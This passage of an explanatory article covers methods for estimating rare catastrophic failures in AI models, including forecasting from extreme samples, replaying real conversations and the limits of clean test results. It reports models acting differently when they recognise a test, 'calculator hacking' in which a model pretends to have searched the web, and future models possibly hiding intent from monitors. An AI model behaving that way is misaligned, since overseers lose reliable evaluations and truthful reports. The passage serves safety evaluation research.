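where M(x) is the action the model chooses and C is a catastrophe detector, which returns 1 if the action would cause a disaster.

Suppose C responds only when 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is active on 1% of tasks. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by sampling. Assuming independence is dangerous because one unusual situation might activate all 20 features together, in which case the probability could be as high as 1%.

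One version of the method works through the network layer by layer. It models the first layer's activity as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, estimates how the next layer changes that distribution, fits a new Gaussian to the result, and continues to the output. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges fundamental flaws in this approach. For example, a Gaussian that fits typical activity well may leave out a feature that matters only in disasters.

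Even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be useful. A system that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested will occasionally misjudge whether it is. Its probability of catastrophe should then be much higher than a harmless system's, even if it is still too low for sampling to detect.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely continuation of random text. They selected tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured on about 4.3 billion samples. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to be much use.

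They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling changes the inputs to make the target token more likely, then applies importance weights, as in sampling by stakes.
- Activation extrapolation records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often it would reach the region that produces the target. The best version split each recorded activity into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts are independent.

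Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. The Alignment Research Center also says that its methods haven't surpassed importance sampling, but it remains interested in them because importance sampling works only if the search can find failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the outputs as random makes it easy to estimate how often that code will occur.

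Their loss function couldn't handle estimates of zero, which were common, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the loss with one that accepts zeros and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also propose an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. If each of eight stages keeps 10% of the cases from the one before, the final probability is 10^(−8), but each stage only requires finding cases that occur one time in ten.

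The paper's estimator did better than the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A company worried about a hospital's records might reasonably prefer the recombination method.

Both sets of experiments concern single tokens in small models. A disaster caused by an agent usually takes many steps, and the method needs a detector that can recognise it, which the Alignment Research Center doesn't yet know how to build.

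### Extrapolating from the most extreme samples

Language models generate responses partly at random, so a request that produces a safe response once may produce a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Even when every response in a test is safe, some requests can have a 0.1% or 1% probability of producing a harmful one, and the highest of these probabilities give some indication of the risk in a larger deployment.

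Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large n,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this shape. The forecaster fits the two constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends the curve. Suppose Q is 0.0045% at n = 100 and 0.67% at n = 1,000, so that −ln Q has halved from 10 to 5. Halving it twice more gives a forecast of 8% at n = 10,000 and 29% at n = 100,000.

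The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, it mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When Jones and colleagues used a test of 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this measure, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

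Researchers varied the instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability for individual questions were off by five percentage points on average, though such answers may not match what a model does when it acts freely.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest probabilities already lie on the curve that describes the extremes. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion, a factor of a million, would go well beyond what they tested.

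A sudden exception breaks the second assumption. If the company tests 1,000 requests to delete old files and every file has a copy, the probability of destroying an only copy is zero on all of them, so there is no curve to extend, however likely the agent is to delete the hospital's records. The method is better suited to a risk that rises gradually across requests, such as the risk that an agent complies with a request it should refuse, which some wordings increase more than others.

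### Estimates from real usage

A developer with an earlier model in use can test the next one on past conversations with users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of past conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A language model then grades the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the researchers measure the same behaviours in real traffic.

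The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour after release but before looking at the outcomes. In 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times, while a test set of prompts that had caused trouble before did so seven times. These cases include earlier releases that the team analysed in retrospect.

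Overall, the estimates of the rates themselves were no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that its rates would equal the previous model's. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

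The preregistered plan also shows how rare a new kind of failure can be before the audit might miss it. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit recognises any new kind that appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the smallest rate they can rule out is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only about seven times, so the audit might miss it. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. They suggest sampling risky cases more often and correcting for the change, but this can't reveal dangers that arise only from abilities or tools the earlier model lacked.

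Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The team therefore had a language model imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When this model could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only services, another model mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

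Outside auditors have no access to private chat records. In a repeat of the chat experiment using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to rank common failures, but the accuracy depends on the public conversations resembling current use.

### When a good result is misleading

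The most basic problem is a kind of failure that nobody thought of. If the company lists ten dangerous kinds of task and there are eleven, the agent can pass all the separate tests and still fail every task of the eleventh kind. Auditing real traffic for unexpected behaviour helps with common failures. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before its first appearance in GPT-5.1, but they point out that this was one fairly frequent behaviour.

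Testers can use the failures they have already found to estimate roughly how often future failures will be of a new kind. If a random sample contains 20 failures and five of them are each the only example of their kind, then by the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, about a quarter of future failures will be of kinds not in the sample. This works only if random sampling finds some failures.

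Judges can also see a failure and not recognise it. If a judge catches a share s of failures, the limit on the failure rate from a clean test rises from 3/n to 3/(ns), so the limit doubles if the judge catches only half of them. The company can estimate s by planting known failures among the results, but this doesn't measure how well the judge would catch other kinds of failure. For lost records, s may depend heavily on whether the judge sees the backup log.

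Automatic judges have the same weakness on a larger scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and found about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts but no real alerts at the highest severity. Zero such alerts in 20 million sessions would put their rate below about one in seven million, but it would not limit the rate of failures the monitor can't recognise. Williams and colleagues warn that graders often need to read a model's reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intent.

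A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

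A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. But if it behaved well whenever it recognised one, a recognition rate of 98.9% would make about 297 of 300 trials uninformative, and three clean trials set no useful limit on the failure rate. Ordinary conversations contain too few dangerous tasks for replaying them to solve this. The company has to build realistic ones, and a request that puts a hospital's only records at risk may itself look like a test. The company can check how realistic its sessions are by mixing them with real ones and seeing whether another model can tell them apart.

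### What a report of results should state

A reader can't work out what a clean result covers from a single pass rate. The report should describe the distribution that supplied the test tasks and which version of the agent it covers, then list each kind of danger with its number of independent trials and failures. It should also state who or what judged the results, what information they had, and how many planted failures they caught. For the company, the main part could look like this invented example, with a separate 95% limit in each row:

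| Kind of task | Source of tasks | Trials | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only copy of a record | Simulated archive | 300 | 0 | 1% | Two administrators with the backup log |
| Paying the wrong supplier | Altered past invoices | 300 | 2 | 2.1% | An accountant with the contracts |
| Switching off an alarm | Simulated control room | 60 | 0 | 5.6% | A language model that caught 45 of 50 planted failures |
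| All tasks together | Random traffic from last month | 50,000 | 0 | 0.006% | Trained raters with the full session record |

The first, second and fourth limits assume that the judges miss nothing, and the third allows for the 10% of planted failures that the model missed. Only the last row covers kinds of danger that nobody listed, and its limit is six times the combined share of traffic from all the company's known dangerous tasks.
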